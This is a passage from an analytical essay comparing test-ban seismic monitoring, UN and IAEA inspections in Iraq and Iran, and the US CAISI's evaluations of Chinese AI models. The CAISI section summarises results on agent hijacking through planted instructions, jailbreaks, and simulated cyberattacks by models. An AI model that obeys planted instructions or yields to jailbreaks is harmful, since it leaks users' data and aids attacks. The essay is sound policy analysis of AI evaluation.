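Seismologists can calculate a system's chance of detecting a test, but Ringdal told parliamentarians from NATO countries that deciding how good verification had to be was "clearly not a seismological problem". Many studies assumed that a system should have a 90% chance of detecting a 1-kiloton test. Others argued that 30% would be enough to deter cheating.

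The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated over a full test ban from 1977 until they suspended the talks in 1980. By then they had agreed on an international exchange of seismic data and, in principle, on inspections. The Group kept working after the talks stopped. The Reagan administration had little interest in a test ban, yet the Pentagon's research agency paid for the American data centre, and two of its staff sat in the American delegation. Perhaps the administration found the Group harmless, and better seismology was useful for monitoring Soviet tests even without a ban.

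### Three global tests

The Group tried out its system on real data, mostly from earthquakes, in three global tests.

| Start | Countries | Stations | Data exchanged | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 37 | 75 | Measurements | 3 |
| 1991 | 34 | 60 | Measurements and recordings | 4 |
| 1995 | About 60 | 43 primary, 90 auxiliary | Continuous recordings from primary stations, others on request | 1 |

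In the 1984 test, countries sent two months of measurements over the World Meteorological Organization's weather circuits to centres in Washington, Moscow and Stockholm. Romney, Campanella and colleagues (1986) report in *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment* that many participants ignored the agreed message format, so the American staff had to keep rewriting the program that read the messages. Others sent messages late or twice. The Americans had to resend 313 of their own 518 messages of measurements.

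The United States designated six stations, while the Soviet Union contributed only one, at Obninsk near Moscow, almost 3,000 kilometres from its test site at Semipalatinsk. Since the routine exchange did not include recordings, other countries also had to trust each government's reading of its own instruments. Still, the test showed that the weather circuits could carry the data, and its message format went into the 1985 version of the International Seismic Code.

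The Group worked by consensus, which was slow. It told the Conference on Disarmament that its report on the test had needed "considerable redrafting", and it did not publish the final version until 1986. That August the Soviet Union proposed exchanging full recordings as well, and in 1987 the Group agreed to try this.

The second test ran for 42 days in the spring of 1991, with a fourth centre in Canberra and, from the second week, a satellite link between Moscow and Washington. According to the Group's report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), 27 of the 34 countries sent recordings. Shortages of money and equipment were among the reasons it gave for some countries sending little. The report contains no accusation that anyone withheld data, but everyone had to consent to it, so such an accusation would probably have been left out. About 20% of the 65,000 signal detections arrived after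 the deadline, and the centres left more than half of the reported signals unmatched to any event.

The four centres were supposed to do equivalent work, yet only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all four. About half of the stations were in or around Europe, so the network picked up quarry blasts there and missed much larger events elsewhere. NORSAR, the Norwegian observatory that Ringdal directed, estimated that the system had a 90% chance of detecting an event anywhere in the world only if its magnitude was 4.7 or above. The formulas used earlier convert that magnitude to a yield of about 2 kilotons at Semipalatinsk and 9 in Nevada. The Group had hoped that a better-placed network would detect events down to about magnitude 4.0 over much of the northern hemisphere. It published these disappointing results, which don't obviously favour any government.

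The Group also acted on them. Ringdal had explained the plan for several centres as a way to make the system's reliability "acceptable to all", which presumably meant that neither superpower would have to trust the other's computers. After 1991 the Group replaced this plan with a single centre near Washington. It also split the network into some 50 primary stations, which would transmit continuously, and about 100 auxiliary stations, which would supply recordings on request.

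The third test began in January 1995 and continued until early 2000. Dahlman counts 60 participating countries, while Console says only that there were more than 50. The test had 43 primary stations, fewer than the 58 the Group had planned. NORSAR (1996) still concluded that the first year had validated the design. The centre's reviewed bulletins eventually listed 99,212 events.

Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, while the Group's monitoring test was still running. The treaty provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations and one data centre, in Vienna, and its networks for detecting underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive material follow the same pattern. Rival governments had written the Group's design into the treaty, which is a strong sign of credibility. The Virginia centre handed over its software in stages, finishing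 in early 2002, and many of the Group's members went to work for the treaty organisation or represented their countries there. In 2006 the partly built network detected North Korea's first nuclear test, an explosion of less than a kiloton.

### Private seismometers near Semipalatinsk

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near each country's test site. By July, American university scientists were recording in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site. The Group of Scientific Experts had taken eight years to hold its first global test, and even then the Soviet Union supplied only measurements from Obninsk.

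The Americans eventually ran three stations around the site. In 1987, with colleagues from the Institute of Physics of the Earth in Moscow, they set off three large chemical explosions to measure how well the stations detected them and how efficiently high-frequency waves travelled through the region. Outsiders had lacked this information, which was relevant to how small a hidden test a network inside the Soviet Union could detect.

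The project also weakened the argument that Moscow would never allow foreign instruments on its territory. A few weeks after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted against most American tests, though many of its members had wanted a test ban for years.

Only the American side was private, however. The Academy was a state body, and it could offer access because the Soviet leadership approved. The Soviet Union was not testing when the Americans arrived. When it resumed in February 1987, it required them to switch off their instruments during its explosions. The environmental group had little leverage to object, because it could not offer the concessions a government could. A Soviet bomb was measured a year later, when the two governments monitored each other's explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment.

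### Why the Group lasted

The Group published its basic design in 1978 and completed its first global test in January 1985, during some of the worst years of the late Cold War and two months before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. The satellite link, the single centre near Washington and the treaty itself are hard to imagine without the thaw that followed, but the thaw explains why governments adopted the system better than it explains why the system existed.

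Sweden's neutrality probably helped the Group get started. Both its chairmen were Swedish. Ulf Ericsson served until his death in 1982, and the members then unanimously elected Dahlman. But neutrality had not been enough for Moscow in the past. The N.Z. Press Association's *Deadlock at Geneva* reported that in February 1959 Soviet delegates said they would have no confidence in internationally staffed control posts even in countries such as Sweden and India. And the Group's secretary came from Norway, a NATO member whose main seismic array the United States had paid for.

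Continuity may have mattered more than neutrality. Dahlman thinks it unusual that the Group had only two chairmen in twenty years, since international bodies normally rotate the job. He has an obvious interest in this explanation, but other members also stayed for a long time. The Soviet seismologist O. Kedrov appears in Console's photographs of the Group from 1978, 1983, 1986 and 1989. An American member, Donald Springer, invited everyone to a reception at his hotel once a session. This is roughly what Haas meant by an epistemic community. Nothing like it existed in 1958, when the experts met for only seven weeks.

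Dahlman also makes the best case for the scientists' official status. The link to the Conference on Disarmament made it easier for governments to send experts and to pay for stations, data centres and tests. Hundreds of people worked on these in their own countries, while the Group met for only four weeks a year. Independent seismologists who designed the same network could not have committed their governments to running it.

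Another possible reason is that seismic waves cross borders whether or not a government wants them to. The Peace Research Institute Oslo reports that when people compared the Norwegian array's recordings with American and Soviet test records after the Cold War, the array "had them all". That seems generous for the very smallest tests, but a government clearly gained little secrecy by refusing to share signals from a large explosion. This was also true in 1959, and it didn't stop the quarrel over the Nevada data. By 1976, though, many countries had sensitive instruments and years of recordings from hundreds of explosions, so no single government controlled the evidence. AI institutes are in a similar position with open-weight models, but with a closed model, as with the Rainier test, one party controls most of the evidence.

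The Group's narrow mandate seems to deserve more credit than any of these. The 1958 conference was also officially purely technical, but its answers determined how many inspections a treaty would need, so each side had a reason to fight over every revision. The Group could report that its four centres disagreed, or that a fifth of the data was late, without weakening anyone's position on whether to ban tests. As late as 1991, it admitted that it had "not yet" addressed how to identify the source of a seismic event, although its full title had included the word "identify" for fifteen years.

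The Group of Scientific Experts left each government to judge whether an event was a nuclear test, and so does the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. This became a drawback when the US Senate debated the treaty in October 1999. Opponents argued that nobody could verify it adequately, and the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48. American and Russian scientists had spent twenty years working out together what the monitoring network could detect, but their governments had never asked them for a joint opinion on whether that was good enough.

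## Weapons inspectors in Iraq and Iran

Inspectors usually have to enter a country to find hidden nerve gas or enriched uranium, whereas seismologists can detect a large nuclear test from another continent. A government that admits inspectors has to worry about what else they will see and whom they will tell. Iraq accused United Nations inspectors of spying throughout the 1990s, and American newspapers eventually reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy. Iran now makes a similar accusation with much weaker evidence, but it has still kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites.

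### Inspectors with two employers

After the 1991 Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find these weapons and oversee their destruction, and gave the nuclear part of the job to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iraq could not sell oil freely until the Council agreed that it had complied, so billions of dollars in oil revenue depended on the inspectors' findings.

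UNSCOM had few employees of its own. Governments lent it weapons specialists and usually went on paying them. Borrowing specialists made sense because few people outside national weapons programmes know what the inside of a nerve-agent plant looks like. The United States also lent a U-2 spy plane and its pilots. UNSCOM relied on intelligence agencies, including those of the United States, Britain and Israel, for tips on where to look. In return, the agencies learned what the inspectors had found, which helped them improve later tips.

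UNSCOM's results are the best argument for borrowing staff and intelligence from governments. It oversaw the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent. It also accounted for 817 of the 819 Scud-type missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. Iraq denied ever making biological weapons, but inspectors discovered that it had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to culture bacteria. Its hospitals needed only a fraction of a tonne a year. Iraq admitted producing biological agents in July 1995, but it admitted loading them into bombs and missile warheads only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August.

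### Listening to Saddam's guards

The organisations that hid Iraq's weapons documents also guarded Saddam, so anyone who learned how they moved their trucks and talked on their radios was also learning how to find him. In 1996 UNSCOM began intercepting these organisations' conversations, using equipment and help from friendly governments, and only a handful of its staff knew.

Scott Ritter, a former US Marine who led many of these inspections, resigned in August 1998. He complained that Washington was holding the inspectors back, and later that American intelligence had taken over the eavesdropping for its own purposes. In January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Saddam's security apparatus. That March, Barton Gellman reported in the *Post* that American technicians had also hidden listening equipment in the relay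 system for UNSCOM's remote cameras and used it to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without telling UNSCOM. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States and other countries had tried to use the inspections to learn about Iraqi security and Saddam's whereabouts.

UNSCOM had already lost its access to Iraq when these revelations appeared. Iraq had expelled the American inspectors in November 1997 and stopped cooperating altogether in the autumn of 1998. On 15 December 1998 Ekéus's successor, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still obstructing the work. The inspectors left, and the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. Many of the targets were the headquarters and barracks of Saddam's security forces, which UNSCOM had spent years studying. UNSCOM never went back. Iraq did have weapons programmes to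 hide, so it would probably have obstructed honest inspectors as well. But the newspaper reports made UNSCOM much harder for France, Russia and China to defend, and the Security Council replaced it within the year.

### One-way traffic

Resolution 1284, adopted in December 1999, created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). It was led by Hans Blix, another Swedish diplomat, who had previously run the IAEA. His inspectors were UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government, and the UN paid them out of Iraqi oil revenue. UNMOVIC recruited widely, trained its own inspectors and bought its own commercial satellite images, which reduced but did not end its dependence on Washington.

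Blix also changed how the inspectors dealt with intelligence agencies. He put one official in charge of contacts with them and let very few colleagues see what they sent. An agency could suggest a site, but UNMOVIC decided whether to inspect it. Blix might later tell the agency whether its tip had been useful, but it got nothing else in return, an arrangement he called one-way traffic.

Despite the new rules, Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC for almost three years. It gave way only in the autumn of 2002, when the United States was preparing to invade. In January 2003 Saddam was still accusing the inspectors of intelligence work, so there is little sign that the reforms had reassured him.

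They may have helped the inspectors be right, though. In less than four months, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found some empty chemical warheads and a missile, the Al Samoud 2, that had flown as far as 183 kilometres in tests. Iraq destroyed about 70 of these missiles under UNMOVIC's supervision. The inspectors found no evidence of active chemical or biological weapons programmes. Blix later said that his teams had found anything at only three of the sites suggested by intelligence agencies, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. The IAEA told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic.

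After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country with more than a thousand people and no Iraqi government to obstruct them. The group concluded in its September 2004 report that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not resumed production, although Saddam hoped to rebuild his capabilities once sanctions ended. This finding is more credible because it embarrassed the government that had funded the search.

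Like UNSCOM before it, UNMOVIC published long lists of weapons and materials that Iraq could not account for, including thousands of litres of anthrax. The inspectors meant that records were missing, but politicians often took the lists to mean that the weapons existed. The Iraq Survey Group later found that Iraq had secretly destroyed much of the material without keeping proper records. The inspectors were therefore much more reliable about what they had seen than about what might be left.

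How much the one-way rule contributed to any of this is unclear. No evidence has emerged that UNMOVIC's staff passed secrets to governments, but they were in Iraq for only a few months. The rule also covered only what inspectors handed over, and Blix later said he suspected, without proof, that the Americans had bugged his office. Governments had less reason to help because they got nothing back, and intelligence agencies don't usually share information on those terms. The CIA admitted in 2004 that it had not given the UN 21 of the 105 Iraqi sites it considered most worth inspecting, though it might have withheld them even without the rule.

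UNMOVIC's findings were right, but they did not stop the war. France, Germany and Russia cited its work when they asked for more time, so the findings had some credibility. But the US Congress, the ratifier in the two-level game, had authorised the use of force in October 2002, more than a month before UNMOVIC, the endorser, carried out its first inspection. The inspectors would have needed to persuade President Bush not to fight a war that Congress had already authorised.

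Saddam told his American interrogators in 2004 that he had kept inspectors out mainly because he feared Iran would learn how weak Iraq was. He was not a reliable witness, but the explanation is plausible, because an accurate finding that a state has no weapons can harm it as much as a false accusation if it has a dangerous neighbour.

### The report, the vote and the war

The IAEA has inspected Iran's nuclear material since the 1970s under an agreement that requires Iran to declare that material. The agency belongs to no single government and employs its own inspectors, as UNMOVIC did. But 35 governments sit on its board, and they use its findings in their disputes.

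In November 2024, at the urging of the United States, Britain, France and Germany, the IAEA's board asked for a full assessment of whether Iran had hidden nuclear material. The IAEA responded with *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). According to The Jakarta Post (2025), the report concluded that three undeclared sites had been part of a secret nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and found no credible indications that Iran was running such a programme at the time of the report.

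On 12 June 2025 the board voted by 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance with its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

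The board set the report's spring 2025 deadline some six months before the attack, so Rafael Grossi, the agency's Argentine director general, probably did not choose the date to suit Israel. It is still understandable that Iranians would suspect the report was written as a pretext. The governments that set the deadline may have wanted the report for leverage, which would be a reason to criticize the board rather than the inspectors.

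### Iran's accusations and the agency's reply

Iran accuses the agency of relying on forged Israeli evidence. Its mission in Vienna wrote that the report's case rested on "fabricated data" (*Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). The complaint about sources has some basis, since The Jerusalem Post (2025) acknowledges that a significant part of what the agency knows about the programme came from the nuclear archive Israel stole from Iran in 2018.

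But the agency did not have to rely entirely on Israel's claims, because its inspectors took samples and found traces of uranium at two of the sites. Iran doesn't deny that the particles were there, but says that saboteurs probably put them there and that it has no other explanation. Sabotage is possible, since Israel has carried out covert operations in Iran, but Iran has not published evidence for it. The agency also matched particles from one site, Turquzabad, to material at an Iranian laboratory, a match that would have been difficult for a saboteur to arrange.

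Iran's mission also argues that the board closed these questions in December 2015, as part of the nuclear deal. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, finds this unconvincing. Its *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* points out that the board closed an inquiry into past weapons work, but the agency must still account for nuclear material, however old.

A more serious accusation is that the agency passes secrets to Iran's enemies. In July 2025 an adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament said that Grossi had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists, according to Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025). In November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, was still accusing Grossi of relaying information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its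 adversaries* (2026).

The main public evidence is a set of documents that Iran says it stole from Israel and that Iranian media released shortly before the war. Iranian sources claimed the documents showed "complete coordination" between the agency and Israel. According to Ynet's *Iran publishes 'sensitive' Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*, one appears to be a plan for an academic panel discussion. Another was an Israeli request for a meeting with Grossi. Israel Hayom (2025) found no concrete evidence in the collection. Both outlets are Israeli, so Iranians have little reason to trust their assessment, but anyone can see that a request for a meeting doesn't prove that secrets were shared.

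Grossi calls the accusation "lies" and says that the locations of the bombed sites were already well known. That is true of the main enrichment plants, but it doesn't answer the charge about the scientists. Israel also had operatives inside Iran, who helped it target air defences and senior commanders during the war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's supreme leader Khamenei orders intelligence overhaul*. Israel's success can therefore be explained without a leak from the agency, though a leak remains possible.

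The agency made its own accusation in June 2025, when Grossi said it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed confidential agency documents (Shafaq News, *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust*). The agency has not released that evidence either.

The public evidence for Iran's charge of spying is much weaker than it was for Iraq's. American officials and former UNSCOM staff described the spying in Iraq, whereas nobody from the IAEA has confirmed Iran's charge. Still, UNSCOM's leaders did not know about the equipment hidden in their relay system, so Grossi's denial does not rule out spying he is unaware of.

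### Uranium that nobody will locate

The IAEA carried out 493 inspections in Iran in 2024, according to figures Iran's mission cited in its own defence. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the quarter before November 2026 the agency inspected only the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

The most worrying gap concerns uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to the 90% that weapons typically use. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts the stock just before the war at 440.9 kilograms, all but 8 of which inspectors had verified. Grossi has said that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to make them. The agency can no longer say how much is left or where it is. It also does not know the location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the war. Reuters'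 *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) notes that inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started.

Diplomacy did restore some access. In September 2025 Grossi negotiated an agreement in Cairo with Iran's foreign minister, and by November inspectors had returned to almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, according to Grossi's statement to the board (IAEA, 2025). This is probably the best argument for having a diplomat run an inspectorate, since an official who only analysed samples could not have made that deal.

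The Cairo agreement lasted ten weeks. On 20 November the board asked the agency to report on Iran's enriched uranium, including its "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels". Iran cancelled the agreement the same day. In February 2026 Grossi attended two rounds of indirect talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva to advise on verification. The second was on 26 February, two days before the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

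For Iran, the board's request was a problem even if every inspector was honest. An accurate report would have told the United States, a member of the board, where the surviving uranium was. Israel is also a member of the agency. The agency's confidential reports on Iran also reach journalists quickly, and Iran's foreign ministry repeated that complaint in Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026). Reuters and the Associated Press described the report of 13 November 2026 on the day it went to member states. A one-way rule would not help, because the agency's job is to report to member states. Grossi has suggested that he could negotiate how and when inspectors see the uranium, to meet Iran's concerns about secrecy.

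Iran still says that inspections could resume one day. An interim deal with Washington in June 2026 raised hopes, but within a week Grossi and an Iranian diplomat disagreed about what it allowed. Grossi said inspectors could visit the enrichment sites, while the diplomat said visits would have to wait for a final deal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In September Iran's ambassador to the agency said that the United States had since broken the deal and resumed its attacks. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, argued that war had made access to the sites "materially impossible", and noted that the agency had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons. By November Iran was also objecting to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear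 agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle remained and accused Iran of "stonewalling". Inspectors have worked at Bushehr, so visits are clearly possible in some places. Fear of another attack would explain why Iran keeps them away from the uranium, but so would a decision to build a bomb. Inspectors might have been able to tell which explanation is right if Iran had let them see the uranium.

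### Testing without a right to enter

UNSCOM could demand entry because Iraq had lost a war, and the IAEA can demand it because Iran accepted an inspection agreement. An AI safety institute has no such right in a rival state. It needs the developer's permission to evaluate any model that isn't open-weight, and the developer can withdraw that permission without breaking any treaty.

An institute may therefore lose access more easily than the IAEA did, or never get it. Its testers look for ways around a model's safeguards, and an intelligence agency could use the same information to attack systems that run on the model. A Chinese company deciding whether to give CAISI access would have to consider where the results might go, even if the testers were honest. An American company dealing with a Chinese institute would have the same concern.

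A national institute could not copy UNMOVIC's rule, because its job is to advise its own government. Blix could refuse to pass information to Washington because he didn't work for the US government. A national institute could make a narrower promise to keep a rival's raw test data from its country's intelligence agencies, but the rival could not check that it did. An international testing body with its own staff could promise more. To avoid the agency's difficulty in Iran, it would also need to report flaws to the developer first and give member governments only a general assessment that doesn't explain how to exploit them.

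## The US centre's tests of Chinese models

CAISI can test Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission, so it avoids the access problems that inspectors had in Iraq and Iran. Its difficulty is its mandate, which requires it to compare American models with Chinese ones while also working for the success of the American ones. According to NIST, CAISI leads evaluations of "U.S. and adversary" systems, assesses the state of international competition in AI, and looks for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in rivals' models. NIST's list of its duties also includes resisting foreign regulation of American technology and helping "to ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards.

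Between September 2025 and July 2026 it published at least five assessments of Chinese models, the last of them with UK AISI.

| Published | Chinese model | Compared with American models | Results on party narratives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Behind the best on almost every test | Yes |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Behind in cyber and software tasks, ahead on one maths test | Yes |
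| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind | No |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About six months behind, or four in cyber | No |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (cyber only) | Well behind the best | No |

### The DeepSeek report

President Trump's AI Action Plan required CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and CAISI published the first on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. In NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

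The first claim rests on the finding that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, by the widest margins in software engineering and cyber tasks. V3.1 did better against two other American models. CAISI's December evaluation of another Chinese model included most of the earlier models' scores on eight benchmarks. V3.1 was ahead of Opus 4 on three of the eight, once by only half a point, and ahead of gpt-oss on six. Since gpt-oss was the only American open-weight model in the group, a business that wanted to run a model on its own computers might reasonably have preferred DeepSeek's on capability alone. "Dominates" is a fair description of GPT-5's lead in cyber tasks, but not of the results as a whole.

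Lutnick had a better case on security. An AI agent is "hijacked" when it obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in the emails or web pages it reads. R1-0528 was on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than the American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and leaked users' passwords. The comparison was generous to DeepSeek, since CAISI chose the company's most secure model. But the press release gives only the ratio, which could mean hijacking rates of 60% against 5% or 6% against 0.5%.

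"Jailbreaking" is the same kind of trick played by the user, who words a forbidden request so that the model fails to refuse it. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American reference models. That gap is too large to be noise, but it may exaggerate the difference between the companies' products. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI runs Chinese open-weight models on its own servers, without any filters that the developer's online service uses, but tests the American models' safeguards with such filters switched on. CAISI warns that tests of the Chinese services might give different results. If CAISI did the same in 2025, the 94% figure is a better guide to what a company can expect from hosting DeepSeek's model itself than to how DeepSeek's own chatbot behaves.

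For the cost comparison, CAISI used a single American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5-mini. It cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to reach a similar level on 13 benchmarks. Choosing a small, cheap model that matches V3.1's performance is sensible, because a careful buyer would do the same. But NIST's headline used the plural, which suggested that DeepSeek's models in general cost more than comparable American ones. MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates, DeepSeek lags* (2025) reversed the comparison incorrectly, saying that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more. This understates the difference in DeepSeek's favour, because if GPT-5-mini costs 65 cents where V3.1 costs a dollar, V3.1 costs 54% more.

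The political finding is the hardest to interpret. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American ones, but someone had to decide which narratives were inaccurate. Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) describes a government memo showing that the State and Commerce Departments were already doing similar work, scoring Chinese models on how closely they followed Beijing's talking points. CAISI did not publish a matching test of how often American models repeat Washington's talking points. As MeriTalk noted, it also left out Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI that others had caught producing misinformation. The result shows that DeepSeek's models lean towards Beijing more than the chosen American models do, as one would expect given China's censorship laws, but it can't show whose models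 defer more to their own government.

Anyone, including DeepSeek's engineers, can repeat part of this work by downloading the three Chinese models and running the public benchmarks on them. Some of the 19 benchmarks were private, built by CAISI with universities and other federal agencies. Keeping a test private makes it harder for developers to train on, but also makes the results harder for sceptics to check. CAISI had earlier tested an American model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for hijacking with AgentDojo, an open-source framework that CAISI credits to researchers at ETH Zurich. By 2026 it was using a private test called HijackEval.

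### How CAISI measured an eight-month gap

CAISI next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It called the model the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher than every American model in the table on one mathematics benchmark, but trailed GPT-5 and Opus 4 in cyber and software tasks.

The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, 7% in English, and even less in Spanish and Arabic. This result would not have suited an American official who wanted to warn foreign customers about propaganda, because most of those customers don't write in Chinese. CAISI warned against comparing these scores with September's, since it had expanded the set of questions.

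In May 2026 CAISI (2026) put a number on the gap. It borrowed a method called item response theory from school examinations, in which each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by about ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times better, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4's score was close to that of GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

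DeepSeek's own technical report put V4 level with models that were only two months old. The individual scores help to explain the disagreement.

| Benchmark | Public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | No | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Yes | 71% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
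| FrontierScience | Yes | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| Three mathematics sets | Yes | 96–100% | 96–97% |

Most of the gap comes from the first three rows. Outsiders can't freely rerun the first two, and CAISI estimated V4's score in the third from a subset of the tasks. The gaps on public tests are probably smaller because contamination raises every model's scores, though a suspicious reader in Beijing could conclude that China is behind mainly where nobody can check. CAISI says it fixed its set of benchmarks before it saw any results. That rules out picking tests because DeepSeek failed them, but not an earlier preference for the kinds of task American companies are good at. A laboratory that both governments trusted could settle much of this by running PortBench itself.

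The Nevada–Semipalatinsk error came from applying a formula developed on American tests to Soviet ones, and CAISI took some care to avoid the equivalent mistake. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set the model up properly. For GLM-5.2 it used a mathematics prompt supplied by the developer, because scores were 5–10% lower without it. These checks cover question sets better than agent tasks. On agent tasks, CAISI gave every model the same software tools and similar limits on how much text it could process. A shared set-up can still suit one company's models better than another's, and CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers'.

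The V4 report also reversed the previous year's finding on cost. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that performed about as well on public benchmarks without costing much more per token (the small chunks of text that developers charge for). V4 was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, and across all seven its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. The page has no quotation from Lutnick.

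### Two more models in July

Z.ai, another Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model in the world then. Its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, an American model from the previous December, and its cyber ability matched that of Opus 4.6, from February. Those dates imply a lag of about six months overall and four in cyber.

The security results were mixed. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, but it resisted for fewer rounds than the closed American models when CAISI designed new attacks automatically. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests even with a jailbreak, and the best jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused agent tasks that involved developing attacks with no stated bad intent, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models.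 CAISI added that anyone running an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. These results were very different from the previous autumn's 94%, and a reader who had seen only Lutnick's statement would not have expected them.

Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3, on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on the 23rd, early enough to warn companies before anyone could download the model. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work.

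The two institutes were frank about the limits of their tests. Moonshot's hosting arrangements restricted which tests they could run, so K3's overall cyber score rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wide margin of error. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The American models ran with their outer safeguards disabled. Disabling them is the right way to measure what a model can do, but a Chinese laboratory could not repeat the tests, because the developers give such versions only to testers they trust. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the shared benchmark in this report and about 21% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier. The difference is small and this time favours a Chinese model, but it exceeds the stated error, which suggests that the set-up had changed.

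This access is the best technical argument for CAISI's dual role. A university could have tested K3 about as well, but it probably could not have obtained the American results to compare it with.

### Awkward results and outside opinions

Several of these findings were awkward for Washington, but some are better evidence of independence than others. GLM-5.2's rapid progress is weak evidence, because an official who wants tighter controls on chip exports can use a strong Chinese model as an argument, and so can an American company asking for lighter regulation. The finding on V4's cost is better evidence. The Action Plan aims to sell American AI to allies, and it is hard to see who in the administration gained from an official finding that a Chinese model was cheaper. The same is true of GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, since the government had given the weakness of Chinese models against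 hijacking as one of its main reasons for avoiding them. These two findings suggest that CAISI's reports were not edited for diplomatic effect, or at least not effectively.

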